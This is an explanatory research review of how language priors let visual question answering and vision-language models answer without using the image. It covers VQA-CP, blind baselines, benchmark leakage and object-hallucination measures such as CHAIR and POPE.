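# Aishwarya Agrawal's critique of language priors and its legacy in research on multimodal hallucination

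## What did Agrawal and her co-authors find between 2016 and 2018?

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a free-form question about an image, such as "How many slices of pizza are there?". It became a standard test for systems that combine computer vision with language after *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced a large dataset of the same name. Aishwarya Agrawal, then at Virginia Tech and later at Georgia Tech, went on to show with Dhruv Batra, Devi Parikh and others that models tested on this dataset often answered from the wording of the question and made little use of the image. A similar worry now applies to vision-language models (large language models connected to an image encoder), which sometimes report objects that are not in the image.

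The 2015 dataset pairs 204,721 photographs of everyday scenes with 614,163 questions written by crowdworkers. Ten people answered each question. A model's answer scores $\min(n/3, 1)$, where $n$ is the number of people who gave that answer, so matching at least three people earns full marks. Because about 89% of the answers are a single word, VQA models of the period chose answers from a fixed list, typically the thousand or so most common training answers.

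If "white" is the usual answer to "What color is the ...?" questions in the training data, a model asked "What color is the dog?" can answer "white" whatever the image shows and still be right about every white dog. A model's language prior is what it expects the answer to be from the text alone, before it uses the image. Visual grounding means that the answer depends on what the image shows. The simplest way to see how well a model can do from priors alone is to score it without the image, which gives the blind baseline.

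Agrawal and colleagues found that a model could score high on the original dataset without seeing the image. Given only the question, it scored 50.39%, against 57.75% for the same design with the image added. Answering "yes" to everything scored 29.66%. People scored 40.81% without the image and 83.30% with it. The question-only model therefore beat people who hadn't seen the image by almost ten points, presumably because it had learned patterns specific to this dataset as well as general facts such as the color of bananas.

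### Three tests of model behaviour

An overall score cannot show how a model handles a particular question. In *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016) tested three trained models on the VQA validation set. The simplest combined one summary of the whole image with one summary of the question, and scored 54.13%. The other two used attention, which gives more weight to the image regions that seem relevant to the question. They were a hierarchical co-attention model (57.02%) and MCB, the winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge (60.36%).

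One test measured how far each question-image pair lay from its nearest neighbours in the training data. Accuracy fell as distance grew for the simplest model (a correlation of −0.41), but the correlation for MCB was weak and not significant (−0.14). Accuracy was more strongly related to how much the correct answer differed from the answers attached to the nearest training examples, falling as the difference grew for all three models (correlations of −0.62, −0.62 and −0.47). For instance, the simplest model failed on a picture of green safety cones because the cones in the closest training examples were orange. The training data included cones and green things, but no green cones.

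Another test used shortened questions. After half the question, the simplest model had already reached its final answer in 40% of cases, and the two attention models had done so in 49% and 45%. The simplest model's accuracy on half-questions was 68% of its accuracy on full ones. The opening words of a question, such as "How many" or "What color is the", usually determine its type, which is most of the information needed to guess an answer from a language prior.

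The last test held the question fixed and varied the image, using the 263 questions that occurred with at least 25 different images. The simplest model gave the same answer for at least half the images on 56% of these questions, compared with 42% and 40% for the attention models.

That 56% should be read with care, because repeating an answer is not always an error. People asked "What covers the ground?" only when they were looking at snow, so a model that always answered "snow" was always right. On questions where the simplest model repeated one answer for just over half the images, it scored 56%, slightly better than its average. In an appendix check that bears more directly on the cause, adding the question to an image-only input changed about 40% more responses than adding the image to a question-only input.

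Agrawal and colleagues labelled these behaviours "myopic", "jump to conclusions" and "stubborn", but warned that the words were only a teaching device. They also called the behaviour "in some sense 'correct'". Standard training rewards a model for matching the statistics of its dataset, and these models had done so. On that view, the data or the test might need fixing as much as the model.

### Pairing the images

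In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) changed the data because the answers to the original questions were badly skewed. "Tennis" was right for 41% of questions starting "What sport is", and answering "yes" to every question starting "Do you see a", without looking at the image, scored 87%. Batra and Parikh are co-authors of the paper, but Agrawal is not, and other groups were reporting the same bias at the time.

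To counter language priors, they gave each question a second image. Crowdworkers saw a question, its answer and the 24 images most similar to the original, and picked one for which the question still made sense but the answer was different. Ten new people then answered the question for the new image. A model that receives only the question gives the same answer for both images, so it must get one of them wrong. The resulting dataset is VQA v2.

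The accuracy of the blind model that Goyal and colleagues tested fell from 48.21% on the old data to 41.40% on the new, and recovered only to 43.01% after retraining, which is still substantial. For 22% of the original questions, workers found no suitable second image among 24 similar ones (a banana that isn't yellow, for example, is hard to find). In about 9% of cases, the second image had the same majority answer as the first.

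### Changing the priors: VQA-CP

VQA v2 still drew its training and test questions from the same distribution, as any ordinary random split does. If "white" is the most common answer to "What color is the ...?" in the training set, it will be the most common in the test set too. A model that has memorised this can therefore score about as well as one that uses the image, and researchers can't tell the two apart by their scores.

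Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, a paper presented at a 2018 conference, broke that link by re-dividing the existing data. They called the result VQA-CP, for "VQA under Changing Priors", and made one version from each VQA dataset. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Pool the training and validation questions. (The answers to the official test questions are not public.)
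2. Group together all questions with the same type, meaning the same first few words, and the same answer. "What color is the dog?" with the answer "white" joins "What color is the plate?" with the answer "white". The same dog question with the answer "black" goes into another group.
3. Go through the groups, placing each in the test set unless it is already in training. After each step, find the unassigned group that covers the most words still missing from training, and put that group in the training set.
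4. Stop when the test set holds about a third of the data, and give the remainder to training.

No combination of question type and answer then appears in both the training and test sets. In VQA-CP v2, the most common answer to "what sport" is "tennis" in the training set and "baseball" in the test set. Because of the greedy choice in step 3, the training set still covers 99% of the content words in test questions, and its thousand most common answers cover about 96% of test answers. Both sets also contain the same kind of images, so a model that can recognise black in training should be able to recognise it at test time.

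The table gives the overall accuracy, in per cent, reported by Agrawal and colleagues, who trained each model separately for each dataset. SAN, the Stacked Attention Network, was a widely used attention model at the time.

| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest training answer for the question type | 32.06 | 8.76 | 23.30 |
| Blind model (question only) | 43.01 | 15.95 | 27.06 |
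| The same model with an image summary | 51.61 | 19.73 | 31.88 |
| SAN | 52.02 | 24.96 | 27.06 |
| MCB | 59.71 | 36.33 | 23.38 |

SAN lost as many points as the blind model, which never received a picture. The match to the second decimal is surely luck, but SAN's advantage over the blind model was nine points on both datasets, and nearly all the rest of its accuracy rose or fell with the priors. On yes/no questions, SAN scored 38.35% and MCB 41.01%. A model that merely lacked visual information would score around 50%, so these lower scores mean the training prior was pushing the models toward wrong answers.

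Still, both SAN and MCB made some use of the image. MCB scored 20 points higher than the blind model on VQA-CP v2. The test is also deliberately harsh, because it penalizes any use of the prior, even when the image is unclear and relying on the prior would be sensible.

### Two remedies

The same paper proposed a model called GVQA (Grounded VQA), which separates recognising what is in the image from choosing the kind of answer. For "What color is the dog?", one component finds the dog and lists visual concepts such as "black" and "furry". This component never receives the words "What color is the", so it cannot link them to "white". Another component reads the whole question and predicts only that the answer should be a color. A final step picks the recognised concept that fits. For yes/no questions, GVQA instead extracts a concept from the question ("green" from "Is the cone green?") and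 checks whether the image contains it.

GVQA scored 31.30% on VQA-CP v2, compared with 24.96% for SAN, the model it was built on. It also beat SAN on four other versions of the split, made with different random seeds, by an average of 7.14 points. On ordinary VQA v2, it scored 48.24%, below SAN's 52.02%. This is roughly what one would expect from a model designed to rely less on language priors, since those priors still help on that test.

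Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018), in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, wanted something that would work with any existing model. Most VQA models turn the question into a vector, the question encoding, before combining it with the image. The 2018 method attaches a small blind model to that encoding and trains the two against each other:

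$$\min_{f,g,h}\;\max_{f_Q}\; L_{\text{VQA}}(f,g,h) - \lambda_Q\, L_{\text{QA}}(f_Q,g)$$

Here $g$ encodes the question, $h$ encodes the image, $f$ combines them into an answer, and $f_Q$ is the blind adversary. $L_{\text{VQA}}$ and $L_{\text{QA}}$ are the errors of the full model and the adversary. The adversary learns to answer from the question encoding, while the encoder learns to make the adversary fail. The weight $\lambda_Q$ controls how strongly training pushes the encoder to do this. If the weight is too high, the encoding loses even the information that a "What color" question should be answered with a color. A further term therefore rewards the full model for being more certain with the image than the adversary is without it.

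With both terms, SAN's accuracy rose from 24.96% to 33.29% on VQA-CP v2 and fell by only 0.1 points on VQA v2. UpDn, a stronger attention model, gained much less on VQA-CP v2, rising from 39.74% to 41.17%.

### The objection, and what survives it

By 2020, researchers usually tested methods meant to reduce language bias on VQA-CP. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, argued that many of these methods exploited the way the benchmark was built. For each question type, the answer frequencies in the test set are roughly the reverse of those in the training set, so a model can score well by avoiding the usual training answer, without making better use of the image. VQA-CP also has no official validation set, so most researchers tuned their methods on the test set. They usually checked ordinary performance by retraining the model on VQA v2, where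 answers are more balanced. This hid whatever performance the version trained on VQA-CP had lost.

To show how much a method could gain from the reversal alone, Teney and colleagues wrote a program that does not use the image. It matches the first few words of the question to a type, then draws an answer at random, favouring those that were *rare* for that type in training. It scored 83.25% on yes/no questions and 49.30% on number questions, above every published method in their comparison. It scored almost zero on the remaining questions, which the benchmark labels "other". Its overall score was 31.81%, half a point above GVQA.

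The trick works best on yes/no questions because VQA-CP groups its data by question type and answer. A question type such as "Is the ...?" has essentially two groups, "yes" and "no". If one group goes to the training set and the other to the test set, giving the opposite of the learned answer is a nearly perfect strategy.

Both remedies look weaker in this light, and Teney and colleagues include both in their table of affected methods. GVQA's lead over SAN came almost entirely from yes/no questions (57.99% against 38.35%); on "other" questions it was 22.14% against 21.74%. With adversarial training UpDn gained 23 points on yes/no questions and lost more than 10 on "other" ones, where reversal is little help. Grand and Belinkov (2019), in *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering*, had already seen trouble when they applied the method to another model and held back a tenth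 of the training questions. Accuracy on those held-back questions, whose priors had not changed, fell from 67.76% to 56.90%. Training was unstable, and the resulting models often missed important cues in the question. (The 2018 paper reports much smaller losses on ordinary data, and Grand and Belinkov could not say why, beyond possible differences in implementation.)

Methods that tried to direct a model's attention did no better. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, examined two that train a model to rely on the image regions people consider relevant. One raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 40.1% to 48.2%, but it reached 48.1% when the regions were chosen at random. The choice of regions made no measurable difference to the score, and the gain came from disrupting what the model had memorised.

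So a high score on VQA-CP is poor evidence of visual grounding. But this objection doesn't undermine the original diagnosis, because SAN and MCB, whose accuracy fell sharply, were not designed for VQA-CP and had no trick for reversing answers. Teney and colleagues demonstrated the problem more cleanly than the original paper by scoring a single trained model on both test questions and questions held out from the VQA-CP training data. Their standard attention model got 79.45% on held-out yes/no questions and 42.98% on those in the test set. On "other" questions it fell less, from 55.66% to 43.95%, which suggests that the extreme reversal of yes/no answers accounts for much of the overall drop. Teney and colleagues still considered VQA-CP useful, provided that researchers concentrate on "other" questions and hold out 8,000 training examples to check how much accuracy a method loses on questions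 like those it was trained on.

Agrawal later accepted the criticism of the remedies. In *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*, Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2022) cite it when they say that knowing how a split was made leads to an "inflated sense of progress". They then tested ViLBERT and ALBEF, two newer models pretrained on millions of captioned images and not designed for VQA-CP. Both still scored about 22 to 26 points lower on VQA-CP than on VQA v2.

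In their main experiment, they trained each model on one question-answering dataset and tested it on others, where the priors differed naturally rather than through engineered splits. Accuracy fell in every pairing, by at least 5.3 points. Part of the fall came from strict scoring that rejected acceptable answers, but a gap remained when people judged the answers. Priors were one of the causes they identified, alongside weak reasoning and unfamiliar question formats, and their effects were easy to spot. A ViLBERT model trained on VQA v2 often answered "2" when the right count was "1". Another, trained on a different dataset, answered "helmet" when asked what a bare-headed skateboarder was wearing to protect his head.

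Recent work accordingly gives VQA-CP a modest role. *VTK-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models, still cites it as a test of dependence on language bias. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj's survey of multimodal evaluation, *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), recommends VQA-CP as a diagnostic to run alongside broader benchmarks, since it varies only the link between questions and answers.

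## How much of an image benchmark can newer models answer without the image?

On widely used multiple-choice benchmarks, recent models answer roughly a third to two thirds of the questions correctly without the image. On two other tests from 2026, they answer fewer than one in ten correctly. Much of this gap probably comes from how researchers built and scored the tests, so a model's score without the image is hard to interpret without knowing what produced it.

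The VQA models of 2016 to 2018 learned mostly from one dataset, and a high score without the image pointed to patterns in that dataset. A newer vision-language model has more ways to answer correctly without the image. It may have learned the answer as a fact, or the wording of the question or the options may reveal it. The model may also recall the answer because benchmark questions or answers were in its training data, a problem called data leakage. On a multiple-choice test, it can also guess.

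### Knowledge or leakage?

In *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) found several of these causes in six popular benchmarks. "What is the capital of Nebraska?" can be answered from general knowledge without the map, and "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?" contains its own answer. Other questions did need the image, yet models answered them correctly without it, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign of leakage.

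To measure this, they scored each model under three conditions:

- $S_t$: the underlying language model alone, before any training on images
- $S_{wv}$: the complete vision-language model without the image
- $S_v$: the complete model with the image

From these they calculated a multi-modal gain (MG) and a multi-modal leakage (ML):

$$\text{MG} = S_v - S_{wv} \qquad\qquad \text{ML} = \max(0,\; S_{wv} - S_t)$$

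The gain is what the image adds. The leakage is what multimodal training added to the model's ability to answer *without* the image.

Their most striking example is Sphinx-X-MoE on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions in 30 subjects. The language model alone scored 25.7%, close to the 22.1% expected from chance. The full model scored 43.6% without images and 44.8% with them. The leakage is therefore 17.9 points, and the gain from images is only 1.2.

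The leakage figure is less reliable than it looks because it counts anything that multimodal training adds to text-only performance, including a greater tendency to answer. Chen and colleagues noticed that language models often refused these questions or answered in the wrong format, and that showing them two worked examples helped. With two examples, the language model in Sphinx-X-MoE scored 35.1%, which would cut the leakage to 8.5 points (own calculation). On SEED-Bench, a general test of image understanding, GPT-4V's reported leakage would fall from 18.3 points to 1.6 (own calculation). Its language model scored 10.1% without examples, far below chance, and 26.8% with them, while GPT-4V scored 28.4% without images. A large leakage value is therefore weak evidence that a model trained on the test questions. The gain doesn't depend on the language model's score, so the 1.2 points for Sphinx-X-MoE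 are unaffected.

Chen and colleagues then built MMStar, a benchmark meant to require the image. They gave 22,401 existing questions to eight language models, without the images, and kept those that at most two models answered correctly. That left 11,607 questions, from which three experts chose 1,500. None of 22 language models scored above 26.4% on MMStar, where chance was 24.6%. The selection partly explains the low scores of the eight models used as filters, but the other fourteen did no better. Sixteen vision-language models gained an average of 20.0 points from the images on MMStar, compared with 5.8 on MMMU.

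### Frontier models in mirage mode

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, ran blind tests on four leading models of late 2025: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro. They removed the images and changed nothing else, so the prompts still told the models to answer from an image. This setup is called mirage mode because models often respond by describing images that aren't there. In a separate test of 200 questions without images, frontier models confidently did this more than 60% of the time on average. When asked for a license plate number, Gemini-3-Pro gave one and added that the plate was from Texas.

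The mirage score is a model's accuracy in mirage mode as a percentage of its accuracy with images. Across six benchmarks, the four models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average. The averages for individual benchmarks ran from 60% to 99%, with medical ones at the upper end. The prompts also named the benchmark, which Asadi and colleagues found raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images. This is consistent with leakage, or at least with the model having learned patterns in particular datasets.

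They also trained a small text-only model, with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On held-out test questions, it beat every frontier model they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Leakage is an unlikely explanation, because the underlying language model came out about nine months before the benchmark. But the small model had trained on questions from the same source, and the radiologists hadn't. ReXVQA's questions evidently contain strong clues to their answers, so the result is weak evidence about skill at reading X-rays. It closely resembles the 2015 finding that a question-only model could beat people who hadn't seen the image.

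In guess mode, the other way to run a blind test, researchers tell the model that the image is missing and ask for its best guess. GPT-5.1, the only model compared in both modes, scored lower in guess mode on all three benchmarks tested. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, it scored higher in mirage mode in 23 subjects, higher in guess mode in 5, and the same in 2. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model acting as though it has an image uses hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when guessing. That may be true, but testing one model with one added instruction can't establish it, because the instruction might simply have made GPT-5.1 more cautious. Benchmark designers who use guess mode to find questions answerable without the image will probably miss some.

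### Allowing for luck

The mirage score does not subtract chance accuracy, which is 50% on yes/no questions. A model that scores 70% on such questions with images and guesses at random without them would keep 71% of its accuracy (own calculation). One of the six benchmarks, the radiology test VQA-RAD, consisted entirely of yes/no questions in this study.

A fairer measure subtracts the chance score from both accuracies before dividing. The table does this for MicroVQA (microscopy), MedXpertQA (medicine) and MMMU-Pro, the three benchmarks for which Asadi and colleagues give counts of blind answers. The with-image scores come from their paper. The other columns are this report's calculations, assuming chance scores of 20% for MicroVQA and MedXpertQA (five options per question) and 25% for MMMU-Pro (four).

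| Benchmark | Model | Without image (%) | With image (%) | Mirage score (%) | Kept after subtracting chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 71 | 57 |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 71 | 57 |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 47 | 25 |
| MedXpertQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 67 | 52 |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 75 | 64 |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 49 | 31 |
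| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 63 | 45 |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 73 | 57 |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 55 | 35 |

After the correction, the models keep between 25% and 64% of their accuracy without images, which is still a lot for tests of image understanding. The counts also contradict one of the paper's main claims, that blind accuracy exceeded the gain from images for every model on every benchmark. For Gemini-3-Pro, images added 36.7 points to a blind score of 32.1% on MicroVQA, and 39.9 points to a blind score of 37.9% on MedXpertQA. Gemini-3-Pro had the best scores with images and the worst without them on all three benchmarks, so a high score on these tests does not require a high blind score.

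Luck matters even more for B-Clean, the method Asadi and colleagues propose for cleaning a benchmark. It removes every question that at least one of the models being compared answers correctly in mirage mode. With GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, it left 428 of 1,730 questions on MMMU-Pro, 514 of 2,000 on MedXpertQA and 240 of 1,042 on MicroVQA.

If none of the questions could be answered from text and the three models guessed independently at random, all three would miss a five-option question with probability $0.8^3$, or about 51%. B-Clean would therefore still discard about 49% of five-option questions, and about 58% of four-option ones (own calculations). It actually discarded 74–77%, so the models did better than chance, but many of the discarded questions may have been good tests of vision. Asadi and colleagues warn that a high removal rate doesn't mean a benchmark is bad.

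GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after the benchmark was cleaned, below the 20% expected from random guessing. The selection of questions can explain a score below chance, though poor image understanding alone can't. GPT-5.1 got every remaining question wrong without the image, so whenever it gives the same answer with the image, it is wrong again, whereas a random guess would be right a fifth of the time. If it repeated its earlier answer on half of these questions, for instance, and got 31% of the others right, it would score about 15%.

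The results on cleaned MMMU-Pro are more favourable. The three models scored 67–73% on questions that none of them had answered correctly without the image, so they must have used the images for most of their correct answers. Asadi and colleagues stress that cleaning changed the order of the models on two of the three benchmarks. In both cases, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped places and ended up only one or two points apart. With about 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about two points (own calculation), so the new order could easily be due to chance.

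### Why other blind baselines differ so much

To reduce the role of luck, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, had five smaller recent models answer each question eight times without the image. They used 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks. Average text-only accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU. They removed questions that the models answered correctly more than half the time, or more than 80% of the time for yes/no questions, which eliminated 40.7% of the total. Random guessing would remove at most about 10% of four-option questions under this rule, even if each model repeated the same guess all eight times (own calculation).

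They then removed faulty questions and those that nearly every model answered correctly with the image. Only 15.7% of MMMU's questions remained after all the filters, compared with 96.0% of those in ZeroBench, a deliberately difficult visual test. The average score of 27 vision-language models fell by 20.3 points, but their ranking barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.98). Questions that are easy or can be answered without the image evidently inflate scores considerably but distort comparisons between models less.

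The blind scores in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) look very different from those in other studies. The study takes 540 images from 21 existing benchmarks, including AI2D, and pairs each image with its original question and four new versions written by Gemini-2.5-Pro. Gemini wrote one of the four from the image alone.

Six smaller open-weight models answered 40–69% of the original questions correctly with the image but only 5–9% without it, a loss of 34 to 61 points. On the new questions, they scored 1–10% without the image. Singla and colleagues overstate these results when they conclude that textual priors cannot answer the questions. Random guessing would earn 20–25% on ordinary multiple-choice questions, so the models must often have had no options to choose from or have declined to answer. A refusal counts as an error, but it doesn't show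 that the text lacked clues. The prompts in *Mirage*, by contrast, required models to pick an option. Singla and colleagues also did not test the stronger commercial models without images, and those models' greater knowledge might help them guess better.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, ran a blind test on a current frontier model, GPT-6 Astra. Their benchmark has 522 tasks about images and silent videos, such as working out whether a car would fit between two parked ones. The model scored 53.6% with the image or video and 6.6% without it. It passed only four tasks in all three blind attempts. Most of its blind successes were on questions with two possible answers, where it picked one and invented details to support it.

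By the uncorrected mirage score, GPT-6 Astra kept 12% of its accuracy (own calculation), far below the 70–80% average for the models in *Mirage*. The benchmark's design explains much of this:

- Answers are free-form, so there are no options to eliminate and little chance of a lucky hit.
- An answer must meet every item on a grading list written for that task.
- People wrote new questions for the benchmark, so a model could not have memorised them from an older one, although it might have seen the images or videos.
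- The tasks exclude specialist knowledge. On an expert medical test, a detailed case description can be enough for a well-read language model to find the diagnosis.

The same model's blind score might well be much higher on MMMU. So the result shows only that people can write tests on which language priors are of little use, not that models have stopped relying on them.

Questions in older benchmarks can also be sorted instead of discarded. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by whether a correct answer needs the image, the text, either one or both together. The method combines an estimate of how much information each source holds about the answer with models' responses when given both sources, only the image, only the text or neither. Text gets credit only where it helps models do better than they would with neither source, which corrects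 for chance in a way the mirage score does not. On 3,000 questions labelled by people, the method identified the necessary source more accurately than earlier methods.

One of their examples is a question about the color of a sidewalk. The image shows the color, but the question and options alone strongly favour "gray", so a model's correct answer doesn't show whether it used the image.

### One failure or two?

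In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) examined the models' internals and argue that mirage behaviour is two different failures. In one, which they call textual bias, a model answers from a language prior and ignores the image. In the other, it forms an internal representation of a false image and answers from that. If they are right, removing clues from benchmark questions would help with the first failure but not the second.

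They compared the responses of two open-weight models with and without the image. A response with the image counted as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer without it, in very similar words. It counted as non-mirage if the model, without the image, said that it couldn't tell or needed the image. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict these labels from the models' internal activations. On matched pairs of reworded questions, linear probes on the models' main internal activations were right 57–75% of the time, where chance was 50%. Probes that used the *change* in activations when the image was added reached up to 98%, but this is less impressive because the labels themselves depend on how much the response changes when the image is added.

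The case for two failures rests mainly on differences between benchmarks. Mirage-like responses were easiest to detect on VQA-RAD, where GPT-5-mini judged that 98% of the questions behind them needed the image. The figures were 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA (own calculations from the paper's counts). Ben-Levi and colleagues also measured how much the question text helps a model towards the correct answer $a^*$:

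$$\text{PHI}(Q) = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_\emptyset)$$

Here $Q$ is the question and $Q_\emptyset$ is an empty prompt such as "What is the answer?". One model averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. The text of VQA-RAD questions therefore made the correct answer less likely on average, and Ben-Levi and colleagues infer that the model was relying on a false image.

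But a misleading language prior would produce the same pattern. If a question about pneumonia makes "yes" more likely, the text will lower the probability of the correct answer for every healthy patient, without any false image. Ben-Levi and colleagues call their account a hypothesis and say testing it would require intervening on the models' internal activations. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), which tries to train mirage behaviour away, likewise describes their findings as correlational.

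## Do language priors explain why models report objects that are not there?

Language priors explain part of the problem. The evidence for them is strongest when an image contradicts common sense, such as a picture of a two-headed dog. It is weaker for object hallucination, in which a model reports an object that is not in the image. In those cases, other things in the image often seem to mislead the model too.

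### Two ways to count absent objects

The older measure is CHAIR, which Anna Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. It compares the objects a model mentions in its captions with the objects people have labelled in the images. It has two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_I = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all mentioned objects}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_S = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

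If ten captions mention 40 objects, and four of those objects, spread over three captions, are not in the images, then $\text{CHAIR}_I$ is 10% and $\text{CHAIR}_S$ is 30%.

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, found that these scores depend heavily on the instruction. LLaVA, an early open vision-language model, mentioned absent objects in 32.7% of captions when prompted for a short caption and in 62.7% when prompted for a brief description. The brief descriptions were about 40% longer than the short captions.

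Their alternative is POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which asks yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?". Half the questions are about objects that are present. The other half are about absent objects, chosen in one of three ways:

- **Random:** any absent object.
- **Popular:** the absent objects that are most common in the dataset as a whole.
- **Adversarial:** the absent objects that most often appear alongside the objects in this image.

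InstructBLIP, the best of the five models tested, scored 88.7% in the random setting, 81.4% in the popular setting and 74.4% in the adversarial setting. Its accuracy on objects that were present hardly changed, but it wrongly answered "yes" for 16% of the random absent objects, 31% of the popular ones and 45% of the adversarial ones (own calculations). The figures for MiniGPT-4 were 27%, 46% and 50%. The other three models answered "yes" to at least 95% of all questions, so the gaps between settings are weak evidence about them.

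The rise in errors from random to popular objects fits a language prior. A model that has learned that chairs are common in photographs may lean towards "yes" on reading the word "chair". But the further rise from popular to adversarial objects must depend on the image. The question names only one object, so the text doesn't indicate what else is in the image. The adversarial objects also cannot be more common overall, because the popular setting already uses the most common absent ones. Perhaps the model recognises a dining table and expects chairs, or chairs are harder to rule out in a dining room.

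The two explanations are harder to separate in captions, because once a model has written "a dining table", it predicts the next words partly from that phrase. Li and colleagues found that about half of the objects four models hallucinated in captions were among the ten most common of the dataset's 80 object types.

Agrawal and colleagues had already found the opposite error on the same form of question. On VQA-CP v1, their re-split of the original VQA data, accuracy on questions beginning "Is there a" fell by about 70% for every model they tested. The usual answer in training was "no" but the correct answer in the test was "yes", so the models tended to answer "no" about objects that were there. This comes close to causal evidence, because the re-split changed the answers that models learned to expect but not the kind of images. It also shows that a prior can make a model miss objects as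 well as report absent ones.

### Images that contradict expectations

In an ordinary photograph, the text and the rest of the scene usually lead a model to expect the same thing, so researchers can test the language prior more directly with images that defy common sense.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *VLind-Bench*, also tried to rule out other reasons for failure. One of their images shows the Statue of Liberty holding a sword. The benchmark runs four tests:

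1. **Commonsense knowledge:** shown an ordinary picture, does the model know that the statue holds a torch?
2. **Visual perception:** shown the altered picture, does it recognise that the statue is there and that an umbrella is not?
3. **Commonsense bias:** given the altered picture and a written description of it, does it accept that the statue holds a sword?
4. **Language prior:** does it still accept this without the description?

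To pass a test, a model must judge one true and one false statement correctly, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. In cases where the model had passed the first three tests, GPT-4o passed the last one 89.8% of the time, compared with 42.0% for LLaVA-1.5 13B and 14.6% for InstructBLIP 7B. Across all cases, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP each passed it about 21% of the time.

Lee and colleagues found no clear relation between these scores and the size of the image encoder, the component that turns the picture into input for the language model. That is some evidence against weak vision as the main cause. But their perception test checks only whether a model can detect the statue, not whether it can tell what the statue is holding. A model that couldn't make out the sword could pass that test and fail the last one, so the final score still doesn't separate the effect of language priors from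 that of missed details.

In *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025) introduced ViLP, which pairs each of 300 questions with three images. One question mentions that soccer balls are typically spheres, then asks for the shape of the ball in the picture. The three images show a sphere, a cube and a torus. Without an image, GPT-4o gave the expected answer to 92.33% of the questions and never gave either of the other two answers. With images, it scored 91.00% when the picture matched the expected answer and 66.17% when it did not. People scored 98.33% on the unexpected pictures.

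Priors explain only part of the shortfall, since Luo and colleagues list misjudged shapes and counting mistakes among the common errors. Removing the misleading opening fact raised LLaVA-1.5-13B's score on the unexpected pictures from 35.33% to 41.50%, as one would expect if the fact strengthened the prior. But removing it lowered GPT-4o's score to 56.00%, perhaps because the fact had made clear what the question was about.

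These scores all come from models released in 2024 or earlier. A newer open-weight model, Qwen3-VL-32B, still shows a large gap. Chen, Hu and Luo (2026), in *When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence*, tested it on 230 pairs of images, such as a dog with one head and a dog with two. On four-option multiple-choice questions, it scored 96.5% for the ordinary images and 66.5% for the strange ones.

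In 66 of its 77 errors on the strange images, the model gave the answer that was right for the ordinary image (own calculation). Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have produced about 26 such errors. In most categories, its errors also tended to match the answer it preferred without any image. A language prior would produce this pattern, but the evidence so far is correlational. A hand with six fingers also looks much like a hand with five, so a model with imprecise vision might make the same mistake.

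### Comparing outputs with and without the image

Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, looked for the prior in a model's output probabilities. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B the random POPE questions, separated its right answers from its wrong ones, and measured how much the output changed when they removed the image. Their main measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_m \,\|\, p_u) = \sum_y p_m(y)\,\log\frac{p_m(y)}{p_u(y)}$$

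Here $p_m(y)$ is the probability of the next word (or word fragment) $y$ with the image, and $p_u(y)$ is its probability without it. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. It averaged 1.20 when the model was right and 0.46 when it was wrong, so the image had less effect on the wrong answers.

This is also a correlation, and it has at least two explanations. A strong prior may have overridden the information the model extracted from the image, or the model may have extracted too little to move its answer away from the prior.

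To decide between them, Ren and colleagues tested the image encoder alone on the questions LLaVA had got wrong. They compared its representation of each image with the phrase "A photo of a" followed by the object's name. This comparison correctly showed whether the object was present 83% of the time, so they concluded that hallucinations come mainly from the language model.

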